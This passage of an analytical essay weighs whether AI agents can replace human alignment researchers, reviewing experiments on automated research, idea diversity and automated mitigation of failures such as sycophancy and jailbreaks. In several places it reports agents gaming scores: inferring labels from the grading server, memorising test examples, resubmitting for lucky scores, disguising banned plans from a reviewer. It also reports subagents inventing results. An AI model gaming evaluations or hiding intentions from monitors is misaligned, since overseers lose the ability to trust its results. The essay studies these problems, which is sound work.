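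Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78 and doesn't describe any production test of the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

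Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. They picked the most common answer to each maths question, ran the code to see whether it worked, or used the server's responses to infer correct labels. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but none of the authors had predicted them. Many agents looking in different places will also find more flaws in the scoring.

### With and without a starting direction

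The PGR of 0.97 came from the team whose agents were given different, deliberately vague starting directions. In Anthropic's examples, one agent is advised to use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, and another to think about reweighting the training data. The agents without directions quickly settled on similar ideas, but they still reached a PGR somewhat under 0.69, almost triple the human baseline.

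To measure how varied the search was, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families. These included data filtering, ensembles (which combine several models) and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step, they computed the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of agents working in family i. If nine agents work in nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If seven work on self-training and the other two work in separate families, H is about 1 bit, the same as for an even split between two families. If all nine work in one family, H is 0. In the team without starting directions, entropy collapsed early as the agents concentrated on a few families such as self-training. Starting directions effectively prevented this.

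The agents may have converged partly because they could read about each other's successes on the shared forum and copy them, but Claude also seems to favour some approaches before it has seen any results. In smaller tests during development, Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large pool of specific research ideas before the agents began work, and that pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew without removing it. The size of the effect on PGR is less certain, because there was only one team in each condition and agents that read each other's findings aren't nine independent tests.

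More agents can make up for a skewed search, but not for a true blind spot, where no undirected agent would ever try the right kind of method. Suppose that the best method belongs to a family that an undirected agent tries only 2% of the time. With nine independent agents, the chance that at least one tries it is 17%. If a researcher instead gives each agent a different family, chosen at random from the eleven, the chance is 9 in 11, or 82%. Matching that without directions would take about 84 agents, which a developer could pay for at $22 an hour. With a blind spot, a list of directions helps only if the person writing it thought of the right family.

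### Does variety improve results?

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety more directly, with a larger experiment. They used MLE-bench, which consists of 75 past machine-learning contests in which agents can win medals by the standards set for human entrants. Across 11,000 runs with six language models, they looked at the kinds of model that agents planned to train in their first few ideas, and used entropy to measure how varied these were. Agents with more varied plans won more medals. However, the stronger language models formed one cluster and the weaker ones another, so this correlation could just mean that better language models have more varied ideas.

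They therefore ran a controlled comparison on 22 of the contests, using DeepSeek R1 as the language model throughout. The normal agents had prompts that encouraged varied ideas, while the others had prompts to propose ideas similar to their earlier ones. With the prompts to stay similar, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points under one search method and 8.4 under another.

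About half of this loss came from two contests on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to train the same model, T5, and kept running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Much of the measured benefit therefore came from having alternatives when one idea failed, which is useful but isn't the same as finding something that other agents would have missed. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect these alternatives to matter less as agents get better at writing code, and suggest that variety may then matter more for exploring the range of possible solutions.

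### Similar answers from different models

If all copies of Claude favour self-training, models from other companies may favour it too. The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models for 50 metaphors about time each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

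Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 750 answers from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of them. It appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers that the original team shared from 43 models, while weaving appeared in only 3.3%. So one idea dominated and the others were rare, though the original team's answers contained 144 different comparisons.

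They also found that the original similarity test detected convergence too readily. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as convergent if they scored above 0.8 on a measure of similarity in meaning. They chose answers to unrelated prompts as the comparison, and those almost never score that high. But 20 to 32% of pairs that answer the same prompt with clearly different ideas also score above 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in general do so two to three times as often as that, so some convergence remains. Nobody collected a matching set of human answers, so it is unknown whether models converge more than humans do. People might also converge on the river, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

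The long tail of rare ideas is fairly good news for discovery, because more attempts will eventually turn them up, as they do with solutions to hard problems. But most of the computing goes to producing the same common ideas again.

Comparisons of research ideas, which are closer to alignment research than metaphors are, point in a similar direction. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the ideas behind real papers with ideas that language models proposed from a reconstruction of the earlier literature. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range and tended to combine existing work. This held across model families and scientific fields, so switching to another developer's model wouldn't have closed the gap. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that models from several providers converged on similar solutions in creative tasks, mostly digital and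 technological ones.

### Agents from two developers

A model can propose an idea in one step, but carrying out research involves hundreds of choices that might lead two agents to work differently. To study these choices, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reused a study in which 73 teams of social scientists had analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, they ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the same task and compared the runs with 20 of the human teams.

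Each run or team produced several statistical analyses. Alizadeh and colleagues described every analysis by 174 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include a given country. The similarity of two analyses is the number of decisions answered "yes" in both, divided by the number answered "yes" in at least one. The table shows the median similarity for each pairing.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
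|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | about 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Claude Code | 0.38 | about 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Codex | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Codex repeated itself a good deal. Claude Code's analyses varied about as much as the human ones, and each run produced roughly three times as many as a human team. This is the best evidence against the view that copies of one model all do the same thing. But the two agents resembled each other more than either resembled the humans. By this measure, adding Claude Code runs to a set of Codex runs would increase variety, but not the reverse.

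Both agents also used some options less often than humans did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs. A quarter used a statistical model with separate levels for countries and years, compared with 5% of Claude Code runs and no Codex runs. Every plan by either agent compared alternative sources of immigration data, while none of the human plans did. These differences are in the choice of method for a question that somebody else had already asked, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have varied as much in choosing what to study.

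*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two frontier agents, from different developers, that took sharply different approaches to the same task. Both worked unsupervised, in an identical set-up, on software for Quran recitation data. One kept its solution general even when this lowered its score. The other raised its score as far as it could, and memorised the examples that the test would use. Each agent behaved this way in all of its runs, so repeated runs of one agent would have shown only one of the two approaches. Part of this contrast is a difference in willingness to game the score, which doesn't make finding a real result more likely.

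### Making copies less alike

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request. In one, they told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. General requests for originality seem to spread answers more evenly across existing ideas without clearly adding new ones. Anthropic's starting directions may have worked better because they gave each agent a place to look.

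The software around the model also affects how varied the ideas are. Audran-Reiss and colleagues compared two agent frameworks that both used OpenAI's o3 as the language model. In one, two kinds of machine-learning model accounted for 70% of the first ideas, while in the other it took four kinds to reach 68%. The second framework shows an agent its own earlier ideas and asks for simple plans first and more complex ones later.

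Giving agents different roles is a less reliable way to get variety. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss and write more than 10,000 research proposals, mostly using DeepSeek-V3. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an estimate of the effective number of distinct proposals in a set. Groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65, the lowest of the five arrangements, while groups playing junior researchers scored 8.08. The experts' proposals got slightly higher marks for quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, although the marker was a language model.

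Larger groups produced only slightly more diverse ideas. When Chen and colleagues increased the group from three agents to seven, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. If we treat that total as the output of ideas in Jones's growth formula, the duplication parameter s is below 0.1, far worse than the 0.5 and 0.7 tried earlier. That estimate applies to agents that discuss ideas with each other, and would be too pessimistic for agents that work alone.

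Chen and colleagues found that agents produced more varied ideas when they wrote them down independently before any discussion, and when they split into subgroups. Subgroups reduced variety in one test with o1-mini, so splitting agents up may not help with every model. The main findings also held in groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that using models from different developers doesn't prevent convergence once the agents start talking. But communication lets agents build on each other's work. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings, and the best was to copy all of them into every agent's sandbox. It is probably better for agents to begin separately and share results later, but neither team tested that schedule on a problem with a measured outcome.

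Giving models different papers to read makes their ideas more varied under some conditions. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics, supplying eight papers at a time. In the four models used for the main comparison, ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6 to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, variety was 10.2 to 18.1% higher than without papers for four of the five methods of choosing the papers. The fifth method, which chose sets that closely resembled each other, gave no gain.

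On average, this advantage had disappeared in the 2026 versions of the same model families, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas without any literature. An agent may also use less than it reads. In 79% of the ideas that Wang and colleagues traced, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on every part of the proposal. A thousand agents with the same reading list could easily build on the same two papers.

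Training can change a model's habits more directly. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), training a small model to explore raised its coverage of seven research paradigms from 0.738 to 0.943, or about 1.4 more paradigms. Nobody carried out the model's proposals or those from Wang's and Chen's experiments, so it is unclear how much of the added variety would lead to more findings.

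People can also supply some of the variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of generating product ideas, using GPT-4o and related models. Humans working without AI produced the most varied ideas, followed by teams in which a human identified the problem and an AI proposed the solution. A safety researcher who writes nine different starting points for nine agents divides the work in much the same way, and writing them would take her perhaps an afternoon.

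## Do agents find what experienced safety researchers would have proposed?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether agents can replace human ideas in safety research. Some agents in the experiment started with a complete proposal from an experienced safety researcher. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested these proposals by themselves and compared them with the methods that agents came up with.

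The experiment covers ten alignment failures, or ways a model can behave badly: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Public benchmarks exist for all ten, so a computer can score attempts to fix them. This makes fixing them an *outcome-gradable task*, unlike much of alignment research.

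### How the agents worked

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. An agent would read the survey and the other agents' results, choose a training method and describe it in a short paper. Once another copy of Claude had checked the code, the agent trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The rules banned both training on benchmark data and copying the behaviour of Claude or any other larger model.

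A method's score on each benchmark is the share of a gap that it closes, like the PGR in April, but here the gap runs from the untrained model's result to a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's overall score is the geometric mean of its scores on them. If its result on even one benchmark stays at the untrained model's level, its overall score is zero.

The agents' best methods scored from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in audits with Petri, a tool in which one model plays a user who tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. But the methods for all ten failures made the small models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues'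 check for lost capability could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor judged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) to involve cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. None of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, so it might do worse with agents that try harder to hide their intentions.

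Anthropic had automated less of this work in March 2026. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) gave an agent one example of a model's bad behaviour. The agent generated similar cases, trained the model on them and adjusted the data mix until the model improved. On a public test, this cut sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter model from 68% to 42%. However, people had already chosen the training method, whereas the August agents had to choose that too. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the agent with ideas from human researchers.

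### Twenty-eight researchers, one attempt each

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average). All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and worked under the same rules as the agents. AI assistants could help them find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures.

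The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

| Failure | Human ideas | Hours before the agents passed the best one | Agents' best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 14.5 | 67% |
| Deception | 6 | 9.7 | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 7.4 | 26% |
| Social bias | 4 | 6.7 | 60% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0.0 | 96% |

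The average time was 6.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 10.9. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one human idea that took eight hours. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, whereas the April experiment's $22 per agent-hour also included the computing for the experiments.

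The humans had a serious disadvantage because they couldn't see how their ideas scored and improve them, while the agents could do this about 150 times per failure. Scoring by geometric mean makes this disadvantage worse. Suppose a researcher's idea closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third. Its average is about 40%, but its geometric mean is only 15%. An agent with that result would see which benchmark was lowering its score and work on that one next, but the researcher had no chance to revise the idea.

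On social bias and reward hacking, all nine human ideas scored zero, so the agents passed them with their first valid method that scored above zero. The only human idea on power seeking failed the capability check, although the table still counts its safety score. On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to pass the human ideas.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and the scoring error had a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), the top score would be about 13 points too high. Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead look larger still by reporting that they closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans only 20%. This compares the average of the best methods from several runs with the average of all six human ideas. Claude's best method was just 20% ahead of the best human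 idea, according to the same summary.

These biases probably don't explain the whole difference. On jailbreaks, the best human idea scored about 10% and the agents reached 67%, a gap far too large for noise of that size to explain. Still, Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, and say researchers at leading AI companies might have developed stronger ideas. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and describes the human methods as "one-shot".

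### What a human idea added

A fairer test would give the human ideas 150 attempts as well. Chen and colleagues did something close to this by giving each of the 30 ideas to a new team of agents. Each team had to implement its idea faithfully and then improve it, but after a fair trial it could abandon the idea if something else clearly worked better. Another 30 teams worked on the same failures without a human idea. The two groups reached similar scores.

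This comes much closer to measuring counterfactual value than the contest does. Once agents were at work, adding one researcher's idea made no detectable difference to the final score. On jailbreaks, which had seven teams of each kind, scores also rose at about the same speed with or without a researcher's idea.

But every team in this experiment began by reading a survey of human research, so the results can't show how agents would do without human ideas. The experiment measures the value of one more idea from someone who knows the same literature. The survey may matter a good deal. Among sycophancy teams with no internet access, one with the survey reached 29.4% and one without it reached 20.7%. That comparison is weak, because there was only one team of each kind and repeated runs can differ by more than this. Even the team without the survey presumably knew much of the literature from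 Claude's training.

So the earlier literature could be very valuable to agents even if one more idea of the same kind adds almost nothing. These teams would have lost very little if a researcher had stopped publishing such ideas in August 2026, but the agents might have done far worse if nobody had published any since 2020.

### Why did directions help in April?

Chen and colleagues also checked whether different starting points help, as they had in the April experiment. On jailbreaks, they gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. Across seven teams of each kind, these teams did no better than teams that shared one idea or had none. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

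The five different ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. But the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. All the teams fell to about 0.4 bits in the second half of the run, whereas in April the variety had lasted.

One possible explanation is that the April result was partly luck, since each condition had only one team. Another is that the two experiments gave agents different kinds of help. An agent given a hint to look at the inside of the model can still search for the best method of that kind, while an agent given a full proposal uses its first few attempts on somebody's particular design, which on jailbreaks wasn't very good. Wen and colleagues had noticed in early trials that agents often did worse when people prescribed how they should work.

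The agents without directions also had a better start in August. They could choose from a survey of published methods, while the April agents started with code for a few baselines. Each August agent also began every new attempt in a fresh session by reading a leaderboard, and it could copy the code for the leading methods. This could easily lead five agents to the same method, whatever they had started with. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the April agents shared their findings too.

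The August result is better evidence because it comes from repeated runs, but it only shows that full proposals didn't help on well-studied failures. A few vague hints might still help on a less familiar problem. The obvious next experiment is to test the kind of directions used in April in the August set-up, with several teams per condition. Both groups have published their code, so someone outside Anthropic could run it.

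### Beating an idea without rediscovering it

An agent can find a method that outscores a researcher's idea on a benchmark without thinking of that idea. Whether the method can replace the idea depends on why the idea was valuable. If a developer just wants a less deceptive model, any equally good method will do. But a higher score doesn't replace an idea that would have explained why models deceive people under pressure, or that would have worked on a failure nobody has a benchmark for.

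One could measure how often agents rediscover human ideas by checking, for each of the 30 proposals, whether any agent that hadn't seen it came up with the same core mechanism. Chen and colleagues describe one pair in detail, the best human idea and the agents' best method for deception, and the two share a mechanism.

The human proposal and the agents' method both start with facts that the model reliably gets right, then train it to keep giving its honest answer when a user pressures it to say something false. The researcher wanted to concentrate the training on prompts where the model had given in. The agents instead added pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything it reads.

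This looks like one of Merton's multiples, with an AI as one of the discoverers. But it is only one pair, and the two write-ups share two citations, including the paper that introduced this kind of consistency training. The researcher and the agents may have taken the same natural next step. Other human researchers are likely to take such steps too, so this sort of idea probably had low counterfactual value even before agents could produce it.

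### Nearly all the agents chose the same method

Agents working on the same failure mostly used similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of agents trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The agents' most common method was usually also the most common one in the research literature.

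Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that shared weights and training could make agents' work more correlated than people's. The August experiment doesn't settle this, because 30 human ideas across seven failures are too few for a good comparison, and the agents could read each other's work.

Convergence didn't obviously hurt the scores, which kept rising as variety slowly declined. On two failures, the agents switched to a different method when it started to do better. But teams made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run, when they were exploring somewhat more widely, and nobody knows what they would have found if they had kept doing so.

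In a follow-up on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues deliberately restricted what the agents could try:

| What the team could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Only imitation of example answers, from any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any training method | 26.4% |

(Self-distillation here means training the model to match the probabilities that a copy of it gives in a different context, such as one without pressure from a user.) The most restricted team proposed more methods than either of the others and still came last. The restriction was in effect an artificial blind spot, and making more attempts didn't compensate for it. Agents with a natural blind spot would also keep producing methods, but there would be no unrestricted team to show what they were missing.

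In a longer run, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best method about halfway through, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. Some rejected methods scored higher, but all of those made the model refuse more harmless requests. It is hard to tell whether little further improvement was possible or the agents had run out of the kinds of ideas they tend to have.

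### Making the agents be original

Chen and colleagues also ran two teams that could only test methods a Claude judge rated as surprising, meaning that a researcher who knew the literature would not predictably have come up with them. This restriction raised the winning method's surprise rating, on a scale from 1 to 100, from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas used for comparison scored 36 and 41. By this measure, the agents' ordinary methods were about as original as the researchers' ideas, although all the judges were Claude models.

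The original methods had mixed results. On sycophancy, the new winner did better than the ordinary one on the benchmarks but worse in the Petri audit, where it was barely better than no training. On power seeking, the new winner matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and was far safer in the audit. An ordinary team had therefore missed a much safer method, and the benchmark scores did not show this.

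There was only one team per failure, so this may not happen often. But it weakens the conclusion that human ideas add nothing, because Chen and colleagues compared the teams with and without human ideas on benchmark scores. If some of those ideas made methods safer in ways the benchmarks don't measure, this comparison would have missed the benefit.

Audits of ordinary methods also suggest that the highest scores matter less than they seem to. Petri rates bad behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better. On deception, the untrained model got 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method got 5.4 and the winner got 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A researcher's idea could therefore score well below the agents' winner and still be just as useful in practice, although this evidence covers only a few methods for two failures.

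### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiment, the agents were much more capable than the models they trained. Safety researchers worry more about the opposite case, in which the model being trained is more capable than its trainer. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this case by having Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable according to Epoch AI's index. The early version had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides.

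Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and training on it closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit covering all ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released version of Opus 4.8, closed 72%. Anthropic says Sonnet 5's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own procedure.

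These results do not show that Sonnet 5 reproduced nine-tenths of the work of Anthropic's safety researchers. The agent chose its best attempt using the same kind of audit that gives the 65% figure, so some of the gain may be specific to the audit. Anthropic also has to address problems outside these ten failures in its full training, and nobody tested whether Sonnet 5's improvements would survive a long period of further training on other tasks. There was also no human baseline, so it is unclear how well a few researchers would have done with the same 60 hours and audit.

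People had also decided what the agents should improve, and the results depended heavily on that decision. When Chen and colleagues gave a prompt-injection team only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks that measure the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks, each also given one benchmark, tested 453 methods in total, and their best methods brought almost no improvement on other tests. The agents produced a fix that worked more widely only when they were given several benchmarks together.

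Agents may do much worse when nobody gives them a target. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports on another study that August, in which Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and his colleagues had agents attempt open-ended research. The agents gave up on promising leads too early and disregarded outside feedback. Kapoor's team judged only two papers by agents and admitted that the test's design was partly subjective.

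## Which safety results might agents miss, or produce without being believed?

An agent makes a human researcher replaceable for a given safety result only if the agent produces the result, someone recognises that it is correct, a developer trusts it enough to act on it, and the developer adopts it before the deadline. Mendel, for example, produced a result that hardly anyone recognised in his lifetime.

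The chance that agents supply a result in this full sense is the product of the chances of the four events, each given the ones before it. For example, the 10,000 independent agents with a combined discovery rate of 1 a year have a 99% chance of producing a result within five years. If we assume, using invented figures, that experts recognise a correct result 90% of the time, that the developer then trusts it half the time, and that it adopts 70% of the results it trusts before the deadline, the chance of all four events is only 31%.

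A human researcher wouldn't make a difference in all of the remaining 69%. If a developer rejects a safety method because it makes the model slower, it will probably reject the method whoever found it. She would make a difference when agents never produce the result, or when people would believe it from her but not from an agent.

### How many accepted results are true?

Suppose agents claim 1,000 results, of which 50 are true, and reviewers accept 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Then 45 true results and 95 false ones pass review, so only about 32% of the accepted results are true. The share is this low, even though reviewers judge 90% of the claims correctly, because there are 19 false claims for every true one.

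A developer could sensibly refuse to act on results that are twice as likely to be false as true. The agents would then have found 45 true results that had passed review and still did nobody any good. Running more agents of the same kind wouldn't help, because the false claims would grow as fast as the true ones. Better review might, depending on what kind of mistakes the reviewers make:

| Review of the 1,000 claims | True results accepted | False results accepted | Share of accepted results that are true |
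|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two reviewers who make independent mistakes | about 41 | about 10 | 81% |
| Two reviewers who make the same mistakes | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| One reviewer, who accepts half of the false claims | 45 | 475 | 9% |

The same reviewer can also have good reason to believe a human more than an agent. If half of an experienced research group's claims are true, a claim of theirs that passes one review is 90% likely to be true. Reviewers could be as confident in agents' claims if agents made fewer false ones, or worked on questions where a false claim almost never passes. A proof in Lean is the best example, although people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

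### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

How often reviewers go wrong depends on what they can use to check the work. Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) divides research into three kinds by how it can be checked. What he calls "number go up" research has a clear score to improve, such as how often a model flatters its users. In normal science, such as biology or physics, reviewers must judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test an interpretation by running another experiment. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, reviewers can only think about a claim and argue over it.

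Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith thinks much of it is normal science. The conceptual part includes descriptions of how AI could cause a catastrophe, overall strategies, and proposals that nobody can test yet. He classifies research by how people can check it, so even a deep theoretical advance, such as Einstein's theory of relativity, doesn't count as conceptual if it makes testable predictions. Questions can also move from one kind to another. Researchers could once only argue about whether models might deceive their trainers, but they can now test some of those arguments with experiments.

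Carlsmith is optimistic about automating normal science because people have a good record of judging it. Experts in physics and biology, for example, have used experiments and mathematics to reach a lot of agreement. Companies also want to automate these sciences for commercial reasons, so they will work on checking what their agents produce, and alignment researchers could borrow the solutions. But he warns that the solutions might come too late, and that some alignment experiments could become very expensive, such as comparing different ways of training a large model from scratch to see which ones lead it to deceive people.

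Carlsmith worries about conceptual research because humans have a poor record at it. Philosophers still disagree about very old questions, and alignment researchers disagree about which work in their own field is good. Agents may produce such work easily, since they don't have to wait for experiments, and Carlsmith thought the models of 2025 were already decent at philosophy. But agents could write a thousand plausible analyses of how an AI might escape human control, including the correct one, without anyone being able to tell which it was.

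He proposes automating the empirical work first and using a huge amount of it to improve how people judge the rest. Agents could run experiments on *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to help people evaluate AI, for instance by breaking a difficult claim into smaller ones or having two models debate it. They could also study the system that produced a piece of work, by examining its internals or measuring how well its good behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. People already rely on this sort of evidence about each other. They often have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but may have no such reason for an AI.

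This plan is promising, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Carlsmith acknowledges that testing a method of evaluation is harder in fields like philosophy, where researchers often don't know the right answer. Even if a method works well on questions with known answers, someone still has to judge whether it will work on the others. When agents are used as critics, a person can usually check whether a flaw they point out is real, but can't easily check whether they have missed one.

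### Two questions that agents couldn't answer

Carlsmith's optimism about normal science is mostly about whether people can evaluate it. Agents also have to do it well when there is no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the Princeton-led study that Clubic covered. In what they call shadow evaluations, they gave an agent the central question from each of two human-written papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, then had original authors review what the agent wrote.

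One of the questions was about safety. A language model's persona, the stable ways it tends to behave, affects things like how likely it is to cheat in training. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and their colleagues had asked whether one can break personas down into separate traits, and measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights. The other question was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

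Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in API credits, separate credits for GPU experiments, and web access. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves. Their early hypotheses were close to the human authors' initial ones.

But they gave up on these hypotheses after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left, it never tried a fundamentally different approach, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had sought was impossible. Viet Nguyen, who led the original research, objected that a few failed signals don't show that every signal will fail. He gave the paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject.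 David Africa of AISI gave the personas paper 2, a reject. He thought the agent had hand-picked the traits, and that the main measure might be circular because it counted the kind of words the model had just learned to use.

While working, the agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded to the criticisms mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One external tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. The agents still had more than half of their API credits when they finished.

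Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have done as well as the AI reviewers. The result therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers can recognise good research. The agents' honesty is more encouraging. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught all five. The final papers reported negative findings openly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating.

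The personas paper may also contain a new alignment result. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on just the style of such answers didn't have this effect. Africa called this significant because it went against expectations, and he knew of no public paper with the same finding. But he found the paper "dense and heavily hedged", and suspected that the agent had failed to produce the bad behaviour largely because its training sets were small and poorly justified. Someone would have to run a better experiment before trusting the result.

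### How much can two cases show?

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents fail. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a quarter of such tests. Even a low success rate might be enough for a developer with a large budget. At 10% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of producing at least one acceptable paper, for at most $60,000 in API credits. Someone would still have to find it among the 20.

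The attempts may not be independent, though. Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about the alarm to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used the kind of real data that the first agent had mostly avoided, but, like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for pursuing the best one. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* also describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact in which independent reruns settled on the same strategies and failed in the same ways.

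The reviewers may also have been harsher than usual. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several of the researchers who designed the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't just report failure, and they had days for questions that had taken people months. Still, the reviewers objected mainly to poor choices of experiment, which more time might not have fixed.

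Anthropic and OpenAI may fix these weaknesses in their next models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5, and work on the Erdős problems showed how quickly a new model can solve what the last one couldn't. The study is decent evidence that agents in mid-2026 weren't reliable substitutes for researchers on open-ended questions, but weak evidence about whether agents could produce a result that someone needs in 2028.

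### Errors that reviewers don't notice

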